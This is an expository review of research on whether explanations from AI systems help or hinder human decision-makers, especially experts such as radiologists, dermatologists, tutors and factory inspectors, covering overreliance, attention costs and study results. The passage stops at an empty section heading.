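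The physicians still did best with the prediction alone. They gained less when explanations were added, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If it is real, persuasion is an unlikely cause, because the physicians were not following the AI when it was wrong. Reading the explanations may instead have distracted them, or a weak reason may have made them doubt correct advice.

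HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied more on the AI when explanations appeared before they had formed their own view. Reading time alone cannot account for this, because the text takes about as long to read in either order. The finding is consistent with explanations being most persuasive to people who have not yet committed to an answer.

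Spitzer and Hendriks (2026) found that explanations can make physicians more accurate. Physicians, including general and specialised radiologists, diagnosed written cases with help from an LLM that was sometimes wrong. When the model set out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought), they were 7.2% more accurate than when it gave only its answer (*p* = .040), and 9.7% more accurate than when it gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings (*p* = .004). If the two figures are on the same scale, physicians were about 2.5% less accurate with the differential diagnosis than with no explanation.

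Spitzer and Hendriks conclude that seeing the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fluent reasons generally lead skilled people astray, because a chain of thought is usually fluent. But a chain of thought may also give a physician several claims to check, such as whether a shadow is really where the model places it, which a generic remark about a suspicious appearance does not. Because the formats differ in content as well as length, the study does not show whether experts do better with longer or shorter explanations. It was also a controlled exercise with written cases, in which a physician who suspects an error can stop and compare the reasoning with the findings without keeping other patients waiting.

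## The view that people choose how much to attend

A radiologist with many scans to read may not check an AI's reasoning against each image, even if she could catch its errors that way. She may instead accept its answer, or ignore it and read the scan herself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people make this choice by weighing effort against reward, often unconsciously. On this account, people follow wrong advice because checking it seems like too much work, and an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier.

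### Working alone, checking or accepting

A user can do the task alone, check the AI's answer with the help of its explanation, or accept the answer unchecked. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice in words, but it can also be written as a formula. If a correct answer is worth *R* to the user, and a strategy leads to the correct answer with probability *q* and takes effort *c*, the strategy is worth

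*q* × *R* − *c*

She picks the strategy with the highest value. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, so it is worth about *p* × *R*, where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a user who does the task or checks the answer always ends up right. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 80 points on average. If the task is hard and takes 50 points of effort, working alone is worth only 50, so she accepts the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. She will check an answer if its explanation takes 8 points of effort to check, because checking is then worth 92, but not if it takes 30, because checking is then worth only 70. On an easy task that takes 5 points of effort, she does the work herself, and neither explanation makes a difference. If the stakes rise and a correct answer to the hard task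 is worth 300 points, accepting is worth 240 and working alone is worth 250, so without an explanation she does the work herself.

This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that, in the study by Bansal and colleagues, the reviews were easy enough to judge without help and the explanations for the law-school questions were too hard to check.

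### Five studies with mazes

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 people online and gave them mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. Easy mazes had 10 squares on each side, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

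| Study | What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difficulty of the maze, with or without highlights | 340 | Highlights reduced overreliance in hard mazes (1.74, 0.89 to 2.76), but not clearly in medium (0.92, −0.31 to 2.08) or easy ones (0.16, −1.68 to 2.17) |
| 2 | Highlights or written directions | 340, half of them from Study 1 | Less overreliance with highlights in medium (1.63, 0.56 to 2.78) and hard mazes (1.63, 0.69 to 2.57) |
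| 3 | How obvious the explanation made a mistake | 286, of whom 31 were new | No overreliance with the most obvious version |
| 4 | Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the higher payment (0.93, 0.41 to 1.46) |
| 5 | Difficulty of the maze or the explanation | 76 | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes, and for easier explanations |

The figures in brackets are estimated reductions in overreliance, with 95% credible intervals. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The figures appear to be in log-odds, so a reduction of 1.74 would divide the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 5.7, lowering a 50% chance to about 15%.

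The benefit in hard mazes is the best-supported result, and it appeared again in Study 4 with new participants (2.47, 1.72 to 3.36). The evidence that explanations make no difference on easy tasks is much weaker. The interval for easy mazes includes an effect as large as the one estimated for hard mazes, and the researchers do not report a direct test of whether the effect grew with difficulty. They also kept only the easy mazes that all six testers solved, so there was probably little overreliance for highlights to reduce.

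In Study 2, the written directions listed each step, such as "left, up, right". People who got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. Since the directions described the same kind of path as the highlights, the effort of following them probably explains the difference between the two formats. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group separately, after Study 1, so they did not randomly assign people to the formats. The result also suggests that adding an explanation does not always make an answer more convincing, though a list of turns is not a very persuasive kind of explanation.

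In the most obvious version of the explanation in Study 3, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. A real AI also seems unlikely to give this kind of explanation, because a system that could detect its own illegal moves could avoid them.

### Putting a price on an explanation

The first four studies inferred people's reasoning from their mistakes. Study 5 measured how much they valued an explanation, using cognitive effort discounting, a method that finds how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for less, starting at 50 credits. The reward offered with the explanation rose if a participant refused the explanation and was supposed to fall if she chose it. After five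 choices, the offer should have been close to the point where she had no preference between the two options. If that point was 70 credits, the explanation was worth 30 credits to her.

People gave up about 17 credits more for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits (just under two cents) more for highlights than for written directions (95% interval 10 to 28). Only 38 people took part in each comparison, but both results were in the direction the account predicts.

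The prices are less reliable because of the rule for changing the offer. Under the formula printed in the paper, when someone chose the explanation, the next offer was the average of the last two. A person who chose the explanation every time would have seen offers of 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and about 34 credits, so the reward would sometimes have risen after she chose it. Her final price would have been about 67 credits, even if she would have given up 90. Unless the formula is a misprint, the method understates how much the keenest people valued explanations.

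Study 5 shows that people value explanations that save them effort, but not that they weigh effort against benefits each time they accept an AI's answer. A habit of trusting the AI whenever a task looks difficult could produce many of the same results.

The mazes also suited the account unusually well. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two preregistered studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They ended both early because the effect did not appear to be large, and concluded that even five paragraphs were too easy to skim. They had originally expected explanations to add work on easy tasks, but later predicted that explanations would not reduce it. Their original expectation is closer to what seems to have happened to the skilled Minecraft players.

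The account passed its tests on a task that the researchers switched to after another one failed to show the effect, though they report this openly. In a maze, people can check whether the answer is right by following the path. Most explanations of AI predictions, such as highlighted words or a list of influential factors, don't let even a careful reader determine whether the prediction is right.

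### What the account predicts for experts

Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the effects of expertise to future research, so what follows is an inference from their account. The main difference is that an expert can do the task alone with little effort. If both working alone and checking lead to the right answer, the net benefit of checking an explanation is

min(*c*(alone), (1 − *p*) × *R*) − *c*(check)

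The first part is the effort of doing the task alone or the expected loss from accepting the AI's answer unchecked, whichever is smaller. If the result is negative, she should not open the explanation. In the earlier example, a correct answer is worth 100 points and checking the explanation takes 8 points of effort. A beginner who would need 50 points of effort to do the task alone gains 12 points by checking. An expert who would need only 5 would lose 3 points by checking. The explanation would be worth opening for the expert only if checking it took less than 5 points of effort, even if a correct answer were worth ten times as much.

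Experts may also find an explanation easier to check because they know what to look for. They make mistakes too, so an explanation that helps them catch some of those mistakes could be more useful than the formula suggests. But under time pressure, even a short explanation can take too long. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of predictions about individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

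The account also implies that an expert who is free to ignore an explanation should lose little by having it available. She can still do everything she could do without it, so the extra option cannot leave her worse off if she chooses well. The explanation could still harm her if she is unable to ignore it, like the Shakespeare experts who found notes between the lines, or if her employer requires her to read it. She may also misjudge its value, since she cannot know exactly what it contains until she has read it.

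The Minecraft players could ignore the panel, so misjudgement seems the most likely of these. They believed each round brought a new partner, so they could reasonably expect the panel to be useful, and one round gave them little time to learn otherwise.

Economists call the general theory of such choices rational inattention, which *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) traces to papers by Sims from 1998 and 2003. A rationally inattentive person chooses what information to take in to maximise her expected payoff minus λ × *I*, where *I* is the amount of information she processes and λ sets how much each unit counts against the payoff. Her best choice can therefore be to ignore an accurate source. Decisions can also get worse even when people choose their attention well. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that in their model, AI advice never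 makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possible states of the world, but can when there are three. For example, a doctor may find the advice decisive enough to stop ordering tests that would have improved her choice of treatment. She saves effort and may consider herself better off, but her patients get worse decisions on average. In an extension of the model, making the advice easier to interpret can also worsen decisions. These are mathematical results about advice, so they show what could happen when people read explanations, but not how often it does.

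### Whether people skip explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered by accident how little attention people may pay to explanations. They asked people online to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered alone, saw a suggestion from a simple AI system that was right 73% of the time, and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw them as highlights, a bar chart or text. To check that participants were taking the task seriously, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the answer the AI had not suggested. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed this instruction. The 283 people in the final sample spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

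People seem to have attended more closely when they had more to gain from it. They took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer matched the AI's suggestion, so the 87% probably overstates how often people skip explanations. Skimming also did not clearly hurt accuracy. Of the final answers given in under two seconds, 75% were right, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds, though people may have spent longer on harder cases.

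Other results fit the account less well. Final answers took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text, so people were not simply ignoring the explanations. Text also made the odds of switching to the AI's answer 6.5 times higher when the AI disagreed with someone's first answer. But people with no experience of AI who saw text switched 73% of the time when the AI was wrong and 77% when it was right, which suggests text did little to help them recognise good advice. People who skim an explanation may be persuaded by it without reading enough to find its flaw.

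These analyses were exploratory, and they provide little evidence about experts because none of the participants were experts in student support by profession. Participants who rated their knowledge of the subject more highly did not spend significantly less time on their final answers.

*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) studied people who thought they already knew a task. Each of 529 people played a game with two simulated diners, in which all three split every bill equally and repeatedly chose between a cheap hotdog and an expensive lobster. An AI adviser calculated which dish would earn the player more points, but players had to move the mouse over the adviser to see its recommendation, so they could easily ignore it. Some players also saw a bar chart of the points they could expect from each dish.

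People who said they were familiar with this kind of game followed the advice less often, although they also said they trusted the adviser more. The chart made a difference only in the least familiar quarter of players, who followed the advice about 40% of the time with it and 30% without. The players who claimed more familiarity scored lower on a test of the game and made slightly worse choices. Their behavior resembles what the cost-benefit account predicts for experts, who have little to gain from help, but many of them were wrong to think they needed little. On average, players made the best choice 59% of the time, while the adviser's recommendations were right 78% of the time in its error-free version and 60% in its worst. Measured skill had no direct effect on how often people followed the advice.

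The chart may have harmed the quarter of players who claimed the most familiarity. Among them, those who had the chart showed lower situation awareness on a test of how the other diners were behaving. The chart could only have had this effect on players who looked at it, but anyone who wanted only the advice would have found it hard to avoid, because Schaffer and colleagues had placed it directly above the recommendation to draw attention to it. They attribute the loss of awareness to cognitive overload in one place and to automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, in another. Overload seems the more likely cause, since these players did not follow the advice more often when they had the chart.

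## Whether the effect holds for working professionals

Few of the people in the experiments described so far were doing their own jobs. A dermatologist or a factory inspector has years of practice and may have to answer for her mistakes. That could make her harder to mislead, or it could make explanations even less useful to her.

Most studies that gave professionals the same AI advice with and without an explanation found that average accuracy rose or barely changed. There are two main exceptions. In one study, clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In another, tutors took almost twice as long over each decision, with no clear gain in accuracy.

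### Average accuracy

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested 48 employees there in 2021 for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). The employees had 13.8 years of work experience on average and knew the products well. Each had 35 minutes to check 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. An image-recognition system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and some randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap of possible defects.

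Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 96.3% for those who also saw the heatmap. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound boards that people pass and the share of defective boards that they reject. Someone who passed every board would score only 50%, even though most boards were sound. The difference between the groups was 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 12 points, calculated from the published standard error.

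In 2024, the same researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.5 years' experience and looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's score and 83.8% for those who also saw a heatmap. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps helped by reducing false alarms. The AI alone would have scored 82.2%, so the radiologists who saw only its score would have done better by copying its answers. Part of the heatmaps' benefit may have come from making radiologists less likely to overrule the AI, which was usually right.

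Dermatologists gained less from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged whether each of 16 magnified skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They first saw only an image classifier's diagnosis with each image. They then judged the images again, and this time the system also highlighted a region and named the visual feature that supported its diagnosis. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = .013; 95% confidence interval for the gain roughly 0.6 to 5 points), which is less than half an image per dermatologist on average.

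In one experiment, an AI's predictions helped neurosurgeons much more than its explanations did. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews this 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a map also showed which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and amounts to one more correct scan for every five surgeons.

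Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK. The clinicians estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy had progressed) from 65 ultrasound images of foetal heads. Their average error was 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with a deep-learning model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when the model also showed heatmaps and similar parts of images from its training data. Based on the published figures, comparing each clinician's error with and without these explanations gives a 95% confidence interval for their effect from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

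The dermatologists, neurosurgeons and sonographers all saw the advice alone before they saw it with explanations. The extra practice they had by then could account for some of the dermatologists' gain. Chanda and colleagues point to research suggesting that doctors remember medical images poorly, but people can get better at a task without remembering individual cases. In the other two studies, practice would also have favored the explanations, so the lack of a clear gain is stronger evidence that the explanations didn't help. Senoner and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning each person to one condition.

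### Following wrong advice

In the factory, workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. Average accuracy alone would not show this, because it can rise even if people follow more of the AI's mistakes. Workers with heatmaps also followed right predictions more often, and nearly three-quarters of them outperformed the AI.

The radiologists' results were less reassuring. They overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw heatmaps and 57.7% when they didn't. Their accuracy still improved with heatmaps because they followed 82.1% of the right predictions, compared with 72.4% without, and the AI was right far more often than wrong. The AI's published accuracy implies that it made mistakes on about five of the 50 X-rays, two with lesions and three without. The drop in overruling is therefore a reason for concern,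 but it is weak evidence of harm because it is based on so few images.

The two groups' results may differ because the workers could check the heatmap more easily. A worker can compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a part is missing, but a radiologist still has to decide what a highlighted shadow is. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without added numerical information. However, people designed those explanations by hand, so the result may not apply to AI-generated ones.

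Written reasons from a language model had mixed effects on tutors. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether remarks to a student were effective praise. The participants had just been taught that effective praise is specific and recognises effort. A 2023 version of GPT-4 gave a verdict on each remark and was right 80% of the time. Depending on the condition, participants saw the verdict alone or with a written reason, highlighted words in the remark, or both.

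Written reasons made people follow more of the wrong verdicts and reject fewer of the right ones (*p* = .004 for both). When the AI was wrong, tutors agreed with it 66% of the time if they saw only its verdict and 75% if they also saw its reason. When it was right, the share of its verdicts that they rejected fell from 20.6% to 15.6%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, these changes should raise accuracy by

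0.8 × 5.0 − 0.2 × 9.0 = 2.2 percentage points

The tutors' accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.6% with written explanations, but across all participants explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded the same way, the written explanations would have lowered the tutors' accuracy by 2 points. Explanations that mainly make people agree with the AI more often can therefore look useful in a trial but do harm where the same system is less reliable.

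### Experience and job title

Among 61 dermatologists, Chanda and colleagues found almost no relationship between years of experience and the change in accuracy with explanations (a rank correlation of −0.08, *p* = .55). If explanations generally made skilled people perform worse, the most experienced dermatologists should have gained least or lost accuracy. A weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of this size, but a strong one is unlikely. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers found that more experienced dermatologists gained more. They defined experience by how regularly the dermatologists used dermoscopy, the technique for examining magnified skin, which may be a better measure of skill than years in the job.

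Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no expertise in inspection. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The standard error of the difference between these gains is about 2.8 points, so there is no good evidence that either group benefited more. These results count against the idea that explanations help beginners and hold experts back in every kind of work.

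Other studies suggest that knowledge of the task can help people use an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which the accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when the AI showed them similar cases, with specialists benefiting in particular. In 2021, Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students for *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025). Participants looked at X-rays of arms and hands, then at a heatmap from an image classifier, and finally at its diagnosis. On images that showed an injury or disease, this feedback helped the qualified radiographers but not the students. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and neither group benefited when it was wrong. Because the heatmap came before the diagnosis, the experiment does not show what an explanation adds to advice.

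In the tutoring study, tutors were less accurate overall than people recruited online (71.2% against 74.7%) and overruled the AI more often, including when it was right. This doesn't clearly show that expertise made them perform worse, because the tutors, though experts by job title and perhaps in their own estimation, were no better at the task without AI. They scored 69.6% without it, compared with 71.4% for the online recruits, and both groups had taken the same short training in effective praise.

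Explanations did not widen the gap either. Adding both a written reason and highlights to the verdict raised accuracy by 2.6 points in each group. Whatever led the tutors to reject good advice was already present when they saw only the verdict.

### Individuals who did worse

A small average effect could still hide large gains for some professionals and losses for others. With explanations, 34 of the 76 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these changes may be chance, because each dermatologist judged only eight melanomas and eight moles, and changing one answer would move their balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. People change some of their answers when they see the same images again, with or without an explanation. Even if explanations had no effect on anyone, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time.

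The gestational-age study shows individual differences more clearly because each clinician judged 65 images at every stage. With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. The smallest changes are probably not meaningful, but three clinicians improved by almost six days or more, and two got worse by more than four days.

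One of those two wrote that the explanations had made him or her "lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. This clinician had agreed with the model on 97% of images without explanations and 69% with them. Since the model's average error was only 9.4 days, ignoring it made the clinician's estimates less accurate. Another clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98% with explanations, and that clinician became 7.1 days more accurate. In both cases, the explanations seem to have affected accuracy by changing how much the clinician used good advice.

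Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, clinical experience or earlier opinions about AI to predict who would benefit from the explanations. People who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved more (*r* = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). With ten participants, the study could have missed all but the strongest predictors. The clinicians were less expert at this task than their job titles suggest, because sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the foetus, not by looking at an image. None of them had used heatmaps to analyse images before.

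### Time and effort

Explanations did not slow the factory workers or the radiologists. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without heatmaps, and radiologists took 10.3 seconds per X-ray with heatmaps and 10.7 without. A heatmap shows people where to look, so it may save as much search time as it takes to read. The factory figures leave out six of the original 56 participants, who did not finish in time. If heatmaps made some of them late, excluding them would hide part of the delay.

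The clinicians in the gestational-age study took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a considerable delay.

Chanda and colleagues measured attention more directly. They tracked the gaze of 51 dermatologists with webcams and the other 25 with a more precise dedicated device. They counted fixations, brief pauses when the eyes rest on one spot. Dermatologists tracked with the dedicated device made 19.4 fixations per image without explanations and 22.6 with them when they agreed with the AI, and 24.9 and 28.7 when they disagreed. Fixations lasted about 0.3 seconds on average, so the explanations added roughly one second of looking per image.

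Chanda and colleagues interpret more fixations as a sign of higher cognitive load. That is plausible for cases of disagreement, where people had a reason to look again. It is less convincing for the effect of explanations, because they added text and highlights to the screen, and looking at these adds fixations even if it takes little mental effort.

More experienced dermatologists needed fewer fixations, especially when they saw the diagnosis without an explanation. On the dedicated device, the correlation between experience and fixations was −0.78 without explanations and −0.61 with them. Explanations may have made experienced dermatologists somewhat less efficient, but with 23 people in that analysis, the two correlations could easily differ by chance.

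The tutoring study found by far the largest delay. Tutors took 5.9 seconds per remark when they saw only the AI's verdict, 10.3 seconds with a written reason, 11.1 with highlights and 11.9 with both. Non-tutors slowed down by a similar proportion. People were therefore paying attention to the explanations, but the extra time did little to improve their accuracy.

The layout of an explanation can also affect speed. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general practitioners with a prototype medical chatbot. The doctors diagnosed 40 patients with lung problems that are hard to tell apart, such as early cancer and tuberculosis. The chatbot explained its suggestions with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and the chatbot made more mistakes in half the sessions.

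Average times ranged from 88 seconds with the table to 106 with the flowchart. Doctors rated the decision tree as the least demanding format, but their speed with it depended heavily on the chatbot's reliability. They took 79 seconds with the tree when the chatbot was reliable and 107 when it was not, while the time with the table rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. Perhaps the tree let doctors accept good advice quickly but gave them more to check when they became suspicious.

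Chu and colleagues found no effect of the format on the doctors' accuracy, which was between 95.5% and 97.3%. With accuracy this high, there was little room for a difference to appear. The study also had no condition with the chatbot's advice alone, so it does not show whether any of the formats was worth the time it took to read.

### Whether any group did worse

The table compares advice alone with advice plus an explanation, in that order, except for the general practitioners, who always had one.

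| People and source | Speed | Accuracy | Difference by expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 factory workers, Senoner and colleagues | 5.0 and 4.9 seconds, not significant | 88.6% and 96.3% | Non-experts gained 6.3 points and workers 7.7, no clear difference |
| 113 radiologists, Senoner and colleagues | 10.7 and 10.3 seconds, not significant | 79.1% and 83.8% | Not reported |
| 76 dermatologists, Chanda and colleagues | About one second more looking with explanations | 79.9% and 82.7% | Gain unrelated to years of experience |
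| 10 clinicians estimating gestational age, Nicolson and colleagues | 17.2 and 19.6 seconds, not significant | Errors of 15.7 and 14.3 days, not significant | Experience did not predict who gained |
| 35 neurosurgeons, Jin and colleagues in the review by Ud Din and colleagues | Not reported in the review | 87.7% and 88.5%, not significant | Not reported in the review |
| 28 breast-cancer clinicians, Rezaeian and colleagues in the same review | Not reported in the review | Lower with more detailed explanations | Not reported in the review |
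| 47 tutors, Chen and colleagues | 5.9 seconds, and 10.3 to 11.9 | 70.3%, and 70.7% to 72.9%, no significant effect | Tutors rejected more good advice than non-tutors, with or without explanations |
| 22 general practitioners, Chu and colleagues | 88 to 106 seconds, depending on format | 95.5% to 97.3%, not significant | Not reported |

The breast-cancer study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) is the clearest case of explanations making professionals less accurate as a group. It gave 28 clinicians an AI's advice, either alone or with increasingly detailed additions, including maps of where the tumour was and how confident the AI was about it. According to Ud Din and colleagues' review, more detail lowered diagnostic accuracy and made the system harder to understand, but did not affect trust. They rate the study as having a low risk of bias but do not report how much accuracy fell.

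The tutors are the clearest case of professionals becoming slower. The physicians in the 2026 skin-diagnosis study led by Orson Xu gained less accuracy from advice with a written explanation than from advice alone, but that difference could be due to chance. The factory workers, radiologists and dermatologists, by contrast, made significant gains. On this evidence, explanations do not generally make professionals less accurate, though some explanations seem to.

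Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of clinicians and medical images, but judged that the tasks, explanations and measures differed too much for a meta-analysis. Thirty-three of the studies had ten participants or fewer. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions or accuracy, 23 reported a positive effect, six a mixed one, four none and one a negative one.

This count makes explanations look more helpful than they are, because the review includes studies that compared AI with explanations to no AI at all. It counts the neurosurgeons' result as positive because their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction alone. Most of the studies were also small, so finding only one negative result does not show that harm is rare.

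### Images that wait and tasks that move on

The professionals in the table all judged something that stayed the same while they read, such as a photograph, a scan or a written remark. A dermatologist who spends an extra second on an explanation loses only that second. In Minecraft, the extra time counted against players because performance was measured by speed. The tutors were also slower with explanations, so they did worse by that measure too. The skilled Minecraft players may have lost nothing by the standard of the image studies, because they all finished the same house.

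Time pressure alone does not explain the difference, since the factory workers had about ten seconds per board and were no slower with heatmaps. Their heatmap pointed to a place on the board that they had to inspect anyway, whereas the Minecraft panel described a partner's rules and drew the player's eyes away from her own work. The boards also stayed the same while the workers looked at the heatmap, but an air traffic controller who spends two seconds reading an explanation may miss a change on her screen. A measure of how accurately she judged the AI's advice would not include that mistake.

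There is much less evidence on professionals who control something in real time. The closest parallel to the Minecraft result comes from the licensed nuclear crews, who benefited from displays beside each component but detected fewer deviations when separate screens gave information about an automated agent.

People may also use explanations less under real working conditions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have been too busy to consider its output, or they may have had better information from the patients in front of them.

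## What slows or misleads the expert

The skilled Minecraft players took longer when the panel showed an explanation. The tutors took longer too and followed more wrong verdicts, and the breast-cancer clinicians became less accurate. These results may have different causes, and there are four main candidates.

An expert may lose time looking at the explanation. She may also use working memory to match it to what she already knows, according to the redundancy view. The explanation may also break her rhythm. Skilled people often coordinate with a partner without much deliberation, and a message that arrives halfway through a sequence can make them stop, reconsider and find their place again. Finally, the explanation may persuade her to give up a correct judgement.

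| Cause | Speed | Accuracy | Reported workload | Eye movements | If she can ignore the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away | Slower by about the time spent looking | Worse only if the task moves on meanwhile | Little change | More time on the panel | No harm once she stops looking |
| Matching it to what she knows | Slower by more than the time spent looking | Worse on demanding cases | Higher | Long looks, back and forth between panel and task | Less harm |
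| Broken rhythm | Pauses just after each message | More wasted or duplicated moves | Little change, perhaps more frustration | A short look, then a delay before the next action | Less harm from text than from speech |
| Persuasion | No slower, perhaps faster | Worse when the AI is wrong | Same or lower | Few looks back at the evidence | Harm only if she reads it |

The predictions overlap, so speed and accuracy alone can rarely identify the cause. Persuasion is an unlikely cause of the Minecraft delay, because the partner gave no advice. The other three causes predict slower building. Neither the Minecraft nor the Overcooked experiment recorded eye movements, so the main evidence for choosing between these causes is what people said about their workload.

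### Slower work that did not feel harder

Paleja and colleagues found that experts were slower with explanations in Minecraft, but reported workload did not differ significantly between conditions. If the panel had strained the experts' working memory, they would probably have noticed. The result is easier to explain if they lost time by looking away to read, which may not make the build feel harder because they aren't placing blocks while they read. People also set their own pace, so an expert may slow down to keep the work comfortable.

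But the questionnaire could have missed a real increase, because players had to sum up a whole build in a few ratings. Suppose the panel raised an expert's rating of mental demand by 5 points out of 100 and changed nothing else. Even if she gave mental demand the highest possible weight, her overall score would rise by only 5 × 5 / 15 ≈ 1.7 points. A study in which thirty people rated both conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise only if the standard deviation of the differences between their two scores was about 3 points or less, and the differences probably vary more than that.

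Fernandes and Sardinha argue that explanations in Overcooked interfered with fluent coordination without adding mental work. Their workload table compares only text with speech. This comparison gives the claim some indirect support because several people in the text group overlooked the messages for much of the game, and so resembled people without explanations. But the two groups had only 14 and 10 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

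The claim about coordination also needs separate evidence, such as how often the two cooks got in each other's way. One person who heard the messages complained of being blocked by the AI more with each round, but the AI may also have blocked people who heard nothing. The voice group is more useful for testing the first cause, looking away. Speech leaves the eyes free, so if spoken explanations lower scores, looking away cannot be the only reason. The voice group scored lower than people without explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

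### Catching a brief distraction

Eye tracking would show how long each player looked at the panel. If an expert spends 40 seconds looking at it and finishes about 40 seconds later than usual, the time spent looking away from the game is enough to explain the delay. If she finishes 90 seconds later, something must also have slowed her after she looked back at the game. A timestamped log of every action could help show what. Long gaps between blocks just after each change in the panel would suggest a broken rhythm, and trips to fetch stone that her partner was already bringing would suggest poor coordination.

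A secondary task measures how much attention a person has to spare. The player might press a pedal whenever she hears a tone, and slower responses would mean the game and the panel leave her less attention for the tones. The tones can come every few seconds, so the task could detect an increase in load that lasts only as long as a glance. The tones also take some attention, so players need to hear them in every condition. Pupil size can also change from second to second, and pupils widen with mental effort. But they also respond to excitement and to light, so the panels would have to be equally bright.

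Researchers can also test whether people took in an explanation. Ma describes a study of house-price predictions in which Abdul and colleagues measured reading time, asked people to rate their own cognitive load, and tested how well they could recall and recognise what they had read. If skilled Minecraft players had looked at the panel for a long time but remembered little of it, the panel would have taken up their attention without improving their mental model.

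### A formula that hid a mistake

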